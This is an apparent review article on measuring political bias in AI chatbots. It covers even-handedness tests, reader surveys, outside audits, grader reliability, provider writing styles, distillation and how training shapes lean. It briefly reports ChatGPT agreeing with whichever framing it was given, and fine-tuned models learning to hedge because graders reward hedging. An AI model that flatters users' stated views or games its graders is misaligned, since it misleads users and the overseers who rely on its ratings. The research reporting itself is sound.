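| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The first four models' scores are too close to rank them. GPT-5's lower score is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt but gave the Claude models their usual one, which tells them to be even-handed. Llama's 66% does not show which side got the worse essays, because a slant in either direction lowers the score.

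Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, avoids the problem with system prompts by reporting tests both with and without one. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. If the model simply passes or fails each pair, a score of 98.3% means about 23 failures in 1,350 pairs, so the test will soon be too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

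### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked the public to judge slant. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). More than 10,000 Americans rated the answers. The raters compared two models' answers to the same question, making 180,126 evaluations in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Comparing two answers is easier than placing one on a scale, because a rater only has to decide which is more slanted.

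On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence because they can't be explained by conservatives seeing every mainstream answer as hostile. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest, although Musk has promoted them as an alternative to "woke" AI.

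For example, raters saw an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty as left-leaning. The answer recommended abolition because an execution rules out a second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

The researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that raters scored every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left. Democrats perceived a left slant in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that raters saw as unslanted.

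Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and raters thought the resulting answers were better. Those answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance" and phrases such as "careful consideration". The instruction sometimes changed the content too. For example, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides. But a rater who sees "this is a complex issue" may check less carefully whether the arguments that follow are balanced. The centrist persona in *Navigating the digital spectrum* made answers milder but hardly more balanced, and readers could easily mistake mildness for balance.

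Perceived slant is a reasonable measure for issues like the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. It would be a poor measure of answers about whether tariffs raise import prices. Hall himself points out that readers may perceive a correct answer as biased and an incorrect one as neutral.

### Audits by outsiders

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models. It sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares:

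| Model | Only left | Only right | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that GPT-5.5 took an exclusively right-leaning position just once. If that one answer is 3% of the total, the Post asked each model about 30 questions. Claude and Grok would then differ by one left-leaning answer, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek by three, which is too few to rank the models in either pair. GPT-5.5 and Gemini would differ by about 22 answers, far too many to be chance.

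Grok gave both sides in only 27% of its answers, although Mediaite describes it and Gemini as by far the most balanced models. Its one-sided answers were split almost evenly between left and right, so they nearly cancel out in the total, but each one is still slanted. On transgender rights, for example, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments. Gab's Arya, which the company says it built on conservative principles, leaned left much more often than right.

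The answers may have been very short. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the Post used the API without personalisation and set a strict limit of 30 words, though The Decoder's longer account does not mention a limit. Thirty words would leave too little room for a recommendation followed by a proper account of the objections, so a model that normally opens with its view and then qualifies it would look much more one-sided than usual. A balanced answer would still fit: "A rent cap would protect tenants from sudden increases, but it would discourage building, so the choice depends on how much weight present and future tenants deserve."

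The Post's categories also treat every left–right disagreement as a matter of opinion. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so an answer that left them out might have been accurate rather than slanted.

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology ran a much larger audit, published as *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026). The team combined each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs. Each combination had three versions: a plain one, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. This gave 24,717 Swedish prompts for each of six models and 148,302 texts in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts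 into six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for it, balanced or unclear, mostly against, only against, and refusals.

With the plain prompts, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced or unclear on 77 of the 107 proposals. This was true of Gemini on 43, Claude on 31, Mistral on 22, DeepSeek on 11 and Grok on 9. At least half of Grok's texts were exclusively in favour on 50 proposals, and at least half of DeepSeek's on 38.

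No model wrote mostly against any proposal, even though the list included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The paper's example of a plain prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is only one side of the question. When Grok writes only in favour, it may just be following the prompt. The other five models averaged +0.63 even on making children eligible for prison sentences, on a scale from −2 (only against) to +2 (only for). That looks more like a tendency to support whatever the prompt names than a political view.

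Proposals that point in opposite political directions get around this problem. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Leaving out three refusals, its score was:

(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

Grok opposed the progressive proposal, on which the other models averaged +0.83. It supported the conservative proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, scoring +1.92 against the others' +0.79. A habit of agreeing doesn't explain these results, because it would have raised both of Grok's scores. Grok was also more favourable than the other models to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants.

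Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with the eight parties in parliament. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, and Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. These distances can't support much of a conclusion, though Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents them as evidence of moderation. The voting guides score each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions, on the left or the right.

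Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a May 2026 audit of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 news prompts, many of them about the US midterm elections. The company adjusted its grader models until they agreed 86% of the time with the consensus of a bipartisan group of experts. Almost a quarter of all answers failed on neutrality. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) led with a 90% failure rate for answers about elections, which counts any failure of accuracy, neutrality or sourcing.

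ChatGPT's neutrality failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times. Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios show the direction of the failures but not how common they were. A model with 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure would have the same ratio as a model with 1,600 left-leaning failures and 100 right-leaning ones.

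Forum AI gave the models two prompts, one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, a failure that had little to do with a fixed political lean. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either.

ChatGPT's failures were the most one-sided of the four models', but it was also the most accurate. About 9% of its answers contained a factual error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. On finance and markets, 43% of Claude's answers and 37% of Grok's failed on accuracy, often because a share price was off by a few dollars or a date by a day. A financial analyst who chooses a model for its political balance could easily end up with more wrong numbers.

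### Why the rankings conflict

The tests differ in the subjects they cover, in what the models had to write and in what counted as slant.

| Test | Subject | What the model wrote | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US politics | Responses to paired requests from opposing sides | The quality of the two responses |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | US value questions | Answers to questions with no stated side | Readers' perceptions of different models |
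| Washington Post | US politics | Answers of reportedly up to 30 words | Which sides' arguments appeared |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish policy proposals | Speeches, essays, posts and other texts of up to 1,024 tokens | Support for or opposition to the proposal |
| Forum AI | News and current affairs | Answers with cited sources | Experts' standard of neutrality |

The two tests disagree most about OpenAI's models, which were the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. Answer length probably doesn't explain the difference. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for several hundred words of objections and qualifications, but a tight word limit should make every model more one-sided, and the other models kept roughly the same order. Gemini was the most balanced of them in both tests, followed by Claude, and DeepSeek and Grok were the most one-sided.

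Either GPT is unusually sensitive to the length or type of task, or the two tests measured different models. The Post tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested GPT Chat Latest, a label whose underlying model can change and which pointed to a version dated 5 May 2026. Putting the same questions to both versions, with and without the word limit, would show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, neither "80% one-sided" nor "mostly neutral" is a safe description of OpenAI's models in general.

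Differences between Swedish and American politics wouldn't explain why GPT wrote balanced texts in Sweden and one-sided answers in the United States. The categories in the Swedish test record only whether a text supports the proposal, so they would register a one-sided text whatever its politics. National differences would explain why the same model looks centrist in one country and left-wing in the other, since a position in the middle of Swedish politics can be well to the left in the United States.

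Findings differ on which way Grok leans. American raters placed it furthest left in 2025, the Post found slightly more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in 2026, and Forum AI found that its failures leaned mostly right. Part of the difference may come from a real change in Grok, because the 2025 raters judged older versions. In the Chalmers press release, the computer scientist Moa Johansson says that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views, and that the Swedish texts reflect more of those values.

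The version of Grok tested can't explain all the differences in results, since the Post and Bruinsma and colleagues both tested Grok 4.3. But their findings are compatible. The Swedish study shows that Grok was more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender, but not whether it leans right overall. The Post's total combines those subjects with others on which Grok still leans left. A test with many questions about gender and migration will therefore place Grok further right than a test with few. Forum AI's ratio differs from both because it leaves out every answer that passed.

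Grok's 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test is compatible with these findings, because a model can argue equally well for both sides on request and still favour one when the user doesn't specify. Bruinsma and colleagues found that all six models largely took the position stated in the prompt. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, 97% to 99% of the texts opposed it, and when it called the proposal a good idea, 83% to 93% supported it. An analyst can therefore get the cases for and against a proposal from any of these models by asking for each separately.

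Gemini's ranking varies least across the tests. Google's models had the smallest perceived slant, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison and the most two-sided answers in the Post's test. In the Swedish test, only GPT was more balanced. However, Forum AI found that Gemini's failures leaned left five times as often as right.

### Whether a model can grade political text

Hall argues in Free Systems that AI companies should not grade themselves on political bias. A model that picked up a political lean in training may not detect it in its own answers, much as partisans rarely notice their own bias. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company's assessment of its own product. The companies also have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes an executive order from President Trump that requires companies doing business with the US government to supply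 chatbots free from political bias.

Anthropic replies that other graders gave similar results. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Claude also rated Gemini and Grok slightly above Anthropic's own models, which is evidence against crude favouritism.

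Agreement of 92% is less impressive when most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Anthropic also compared the graders' overall even-handedness scores for each model and found a correlation of 0.86 between the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and those from GPT-5. With so few models, one that scores far below the rest, as Llama 4 did, can produce a high correlation even if the graders rank the others differently.

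In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports using GPT-5 to regrade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. Llama 4's even-handedness score changed the most. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, instead of doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side got better arguments and more evidence. Claude failed both kinds of pair. The two graders seem to have differed in how equal the responses had to be to pass, and the appendix contains no sign that either grader favoured a party.

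Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then measures even-handedness by its own definition, a problem that adding a second grading model can't solve. GPT-5 applied the same definition, so its agreement shows that the instructions were fairly clear, but not that they describe what people mean by bias. Anthropic has at least published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can change the definition and run the test again. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers that it also wrote, and in its account it mentions no check by another company's model.

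Hall's objection gets more support from his team's finding that models' ratings of political bias often differed from those of Americans who read the same answers. Grader models are therefore a poor substitute for a survey of perceived slant, although readers can also be wrong when the facts favour one side.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were uneven at detecting extreme political bias in text, but that their positions on political questionnaires did not significantly predict their classification errors. Choosing a grader with a centrist questionnaire score would therefore not guarantee fair grading.

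An outside auditor removes the conflict of interest, but a model often still does the grading. In the Swedish study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded texts that included those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two human coders had not yet finished checking a sample of 540. Forum AI's 86% agreement with experts should also be compared with a baseline. If a quarter of answers fail on neutrality, a grader that passed every answer would be right 75% of the time.

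Researchers could use paired prompts to test the graders themselves. They would take an essay in favour of a wealth tax, write a matching essay against the tax with the same length, tone and strength of evidence, and have the grader score both for bias. If the essay for the tax scored 0.1 and the essay against it 0.3, and the gap persisted across many such pairs, the grader would have a slant of its own.

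## Differences in writing style between providers

Two models can take the same position, give both sides equal space and still write so differently that a regular user could tell them apart. Researchers measure this by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts by which model wrote them. They send the same prompts to several models, train the classifier on some of the labeled answers, and test it on the rest. If five models wrote in exactly the same way, the classifier could only guess and would be right 20% of the time. A score well above that means the texts differ systematically, even if nobody can describe the differences.

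### Recognising a model from its text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000. It named the right model 97.1% of the time. To find out what gave the models away, the researchers removed information from the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left:

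| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with the text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |

Vocabulary was enough to identify which model wrote most answers. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A classifier given only the first token named the right model about half the time.

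A translation into Chinese contains none of the original English words, so that classifier must have relied on something else, such as which points a model made and in how much detail. The test therefore measures more than style as defined earlier. A classifier could also use slant, for example if one model always put landlords before tenants. But Sun and colleagues used general prompts rather than political ones, so their scores are not evidence of slant.

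Models can still be told apart when prompts ask for a particular length or layout. In a separate test on four small models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, accuracy in telling them apart was 96.3% with ordinary prompts. It fell only to 93.0% when prompts limited responses to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. The researchers did not repeat this test on the five commercial models.

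A classifier's high accuracy shows that a difference in style is reliable, but not that it matters. If a model began every answer with "Certainly!" and otherwise wrote exactly like other models, a classifier would identify it every time.

### House styles of the largest providers

By December 2026, some models could recognise others without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 providers. They showed five current models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without examples or a list of candidates. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right provider:

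| Model naming the author | Texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts by the other eight providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the models named the best-known providers too often. Fable 5.2 attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, but Claude models had written only about half of them (about 297).

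The three best models rarely identified the exact version of the model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 did so for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three usually named an older model from the same company, which suggests that much of a provider's style stays the same from one version to the next.

Each model also had to explain its answers. Desai and colleagues sorted the explanations into recurring traits and kept those that set one provider apart:

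| Provider | Wording | Evidence and argument | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aphorisms and balanced contrasts | Hedges claims and points out gaps in the evidence | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic | Dry wit and quiet endings | Treats opposing views charitably, often conceding a point before answering it | Spaces around dashes |
| Google | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers and clichés | Invents named sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

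These profiles are based on the models' explanations, which may not reflect what determined their answers. The best three models largely agreed, however, which makes it less likely that they invented the traits. The task also encouraged some of these traits. The models that wrote the news articles received only a topic and a length, so they had no real interviews to quote. Gemini may invent far fewer sources when an analyst supplies the documents.

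### Why Kimi K3 reads like Claude

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 77% of those by its successor, K2.6. It correctly attributed 0% of the texts by Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon all misattributed nearly every K3 text to Claude.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, could explain the change. The new model learns to reproduce the example answers, so it can pick up their phrasing along with their content. Sun and colleagues found in two experiments that a fine-tuned model's style came mainly from the example answers. When they fine-tuned two different pretrained models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they fine-tuned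 two copies of one pretrained model on answers from two different models, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

There are also reports that Moonshot distilled Claude. Desai and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Moonshot campaign between May and July 2026, and an advisory in which US agencies state that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

The misattributions alone are weaker evidence, because a model that doesn't recognise a new writer may name a familiar one. Opus 5.5 and Argon had already attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude. Desai and colleagues therefore compared the texts without a model's judgement, by counting the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They converted each count to a common scale, in standard deviations. The distance between two models is the average difference across these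 counts. If one model scored 0.3 higher than another on "the" and 0.1 lower on "and", the distance on those two words would be 0.2.

K3's writing style was between 0.21 and 0.24 from that of its nearest neighbour, a Claude model. For comparison, two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart, and earlier Kimi models were at least 0.27 from their nearest neighbours. K3 was still closest to Claude after adjusting for the dense style that many recent models share, so the resemblance is real, though its cause is unclear.

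Deliberate distillation is a more likely source of K3's Claude-like style than the AI-written text now common on the public web. The web probably did not change enough between K2.6 in April and K3 in July to explain such a sudden shift. Style is still an unreliable test for distillation. Anthropic also reported that Alibaba distilled Claude into its Qwen3.5 to 3.7 models, yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the texts by one of them, Qwen3.6 27B, to Alibaba.

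A shared style does not prove a shared political lean, since none of these tests compared the positions the models took. Still, an analyst who asks Claude and K3 for two independent opinions should be cautious about treating their agreement as confirmation.

### Style that can change a conclusion

Hedging, strong adjectives and concessions to the other side might change a reader's mind about a rent cap, but spaces around dashes are unlikely to. To find out which features matter, researchers would have to change one feature, keep the content the same and see whether readers reached a different conclusion. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues did this, because they were studying whether a text reveals its author.

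Steyvers and colleagues, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer, whether or not it was accurate. A provider whose models write at length could therefore seem more reliable than it is.

Analysts rely heavily on words for probability, and these words also affect judgement. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models put forecasts into words. Each forecast was a list of 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The researchers scored both choices from 0 to 1. A model lost points if it used a stronger phrase for a lower value, or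 if it never used some of the phrases.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the other eight models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. No model scored above 0.40 on certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how widely the estimates varied. Hedging is useful when it reflects weak evidence, but readers cannot use a hedge that appears in every forecast to decide which forecasts to trust.

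The low scores for certainty are partly due to the test. Even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of no more than about seven percentage points, so a model lost points when it sensibly avoided describing them as "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the forecasts as their measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The study also can't rank providers, because seven of the models were freely downloadable, most of them small, and the other two both came from OpenAI.

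Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that all nine models they tested tended to choose phrases that were too strong for the probability. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by about eight percentage points on average, but it overstated and understated almost equally, so its net overstatement was only about one point. Petridis and colleagues tested the reverse step by asking 19 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, what number a word stands for. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher numbers. They put "possible" at about 51%, compared with an average of 37% for people. If a model uses "possible" for an even chance, many readers will take the chance to be lower than the model's estimate. This is the opposite of the error in the first study, so readers can't apply a single correction to every model.

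When Petridis and colleagues asked the models to explain their numbers, each model became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. The same word in reports from two providers may therefore stand for different probabilities. Readers also interpret such words differently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%.

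### One probability in two wordings

Suppose two models both estimate a 30% chance that Massachusetts will adopt a rent cap within two years. One tells the property fund that a cap is "possible", and the other that a cap is "doubtful". The fund is considering a building that would gain $10 million in value without a cap and lose $15 million with one. At 30%, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or $2.5 million. The analyst, however, has to guess the probability from the word:

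| Wording | Probability the analyst infers | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| "A 30% chance" | 30% | +$2.5 million |
| "Possible" | 50% | −$2.5 million |
| "Doubtful" | 20% | +$5.0 million |

The first model's wording would lead the fund to reject a good purchase, and the second's would make the purchase look twice as good as it is. The numbers are invented, but the misreading of "possible" is realistic. Petridis and colleagues report that some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

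The wording could influence the analyst even if they inferred 30% from both words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) explains that "possible" directs attention to the event happening and "doubtful" to it not happening. An analyst who reads "possible" may therefore be more likely to plan for a cap than one who reads "doubtful". Putting the number beside the word would prevent the wrong calculation but might not remove this effect. Teigen suggests alternating between the two ways of describing an outcome, so the fund's report could give both a 30% chance of a cap and a 70% chance of no cap.

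### Grader models that reward hedging

Style can also influence the grader models that score other models' answers. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, took 96 answers that a small model had given to questions about pictures. They used fixed rules to change phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added a stock opening and a sentence of filler. For example, "It is empty" became "It appears to be empty". The edits added no new facts about the picture, but all three graders gave higher average scores to the edited answers:

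| Grader model | Original answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

Some of the increase in scores may have been deserved, because the graders judged that more than half of the original answers described things not in the picture, and a hedged mistake is arguably better than a confident one. The filler deserved no credit, but Liang and colleagues added it together with the hedges, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

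To reduce the effect of length, a second analysis used only pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15%. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated the answers, and those it rated higher contained 1.48 times as many hedges as those it rated lower. The answers in a pair also differed in content, so GPT-4V may have preferred some for other reasons. When the researchers instead chose the better answer by how well it matched the picture, using signals from inside the model, the ratio was only 1.02.

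Developers use such ratings in fine-tuning, so a model can pick up a grader's stylistic preferences. After Liang and colleagues trained a model to favour answers that a grader had rated higher, it used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one test, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98%.

All of this evidence comes from questions about pictures, so it may not apply to the graders of political text discussed earlier. If they also give hedged text higher scores, a firm that uses a grader to compare two providers' market reports could choose the provider whose reports hedge more.

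## How training data and fine-tuning produce political lean

If raters reward hedging, a model can learn to hedge, and if they favour one side's arguments, it could learn a political lean in the same way. But a model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including political opinions, before anyone rates its answers. Experiments show that both stages can move a model left or right. It is much harder to find out which stage gave a particular commercial model its lean.

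### What pretraining makes likely

During pretraining, software adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the token that comes next in each document becomes more probable. After enough repetitions, the model's probabilities resemble the frequencies in the text. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages that begin "Rent control has", and 640 of them praise the policy. A well-trained model will continue those words with praise about 64% of the time. If the developer adds 600 hostile passages with the same opening from landlords' newsletters to the training data, the share falls to about 40%.

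The wording of a prompt affects which political view a pretrained model expresses. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". After an opening about the Heritage Foundation, it wrote as if it were the conservative foundation. A model at this stage imitates whoever probably wrote the opening, so it can lean one way on average without taking a consistent position.

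Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether training on partisan text shifts a model's political lean. They continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, with separate news and Reddit collections for each. Left-wing text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass Test, and right-wing text moved them right. Only the added text differed between versions of the same model, so it must have caused the difference in lean.

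Training on left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on identical examples of misinformation and hate speech. The table gives their scores out of 100:

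| Added pretraining text | Misinformation | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | not given | not given |
| Left-wing news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Right-wing news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

The left-trained versions were also stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones, and the right-trained versions did the reverse. Pretraining text can therefore affect a later task even when the fine-tuning is the same. Politics may not explain the whole gap, because the left-wing and right-wing collections also differed in subject and vocabulary. RoBERTa is very small by current standards, and it is designed to fill in missing words rather than hold conversations.

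### Counting the politics in open datasets

A cheaper approach is to measure the political content of a model's training data and compare it with the model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is published. They used two language models to label samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

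| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs (OLMo 3) | Fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

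More than 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, and most of those were unrelated to politics. The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Counting news articles by their outlets' known lean, which needed no labelling model, also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

The researchers also measured support for eight kinds of policy, such as more social welfare or tighter limits on migration. For each, they subtracted the number of documents opposing it from the number supporting it and divided by the total. With 300 documents for and 100 against, the score would be 0.5. They scored the models' positions based on the models' answers to 239 statements used in European voting guides. The scores for the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88.

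That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. OLMo 3 would probably have matched Falcon 2's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation does not establish cause. More usefully, they found that OLMo 3 already supported and opposed broadly the same policies after pretraining as it did after fine-tuning, though less consistently.

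### How example answers and ratings change a model

Fine-tuning usually begins with examples of requests and good replies. As in pretraining, the software raises the probability of each token in the example. If thousands of replies to political questions set out arguments on both sides, the model will tend to do the same for questions that were not among the examples.

Preference training comes next. People or grader models compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will prefer:

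P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters prefer an answer supporting a rent cap (A) to one opposing it (B) 62% of the time. A's score, r_A, will then be about 0.5 higher than B's score, r_B. The developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its previous behaviour. Ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

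With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148. A model that used to write each answer half the time would now support the cap more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation shows how a modest majority among raters could lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, uses no separate reward model but is designed to reach the same result.

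Early OpenAI models showed a similar loss of variety. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared nine models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys and scored how closely they matched. A score of 1 means the model spreads its answers across the options exactly as the surveyed group does.

| Model | Stage | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
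| OpenAI davinci | Pretraining only | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned | 0.683 | 0.721 |
| AI21 j1-grande | Pretraining only | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Fine-tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's fine-tuned model matched both liberals and conservatives less well than the older model did, but its match with conservatives fell further. It typically gave one option a probability above 99%, while people within each group disagree with one another. The fine-tuned model from AI21, an Israeli company, shifted the same way, but less.

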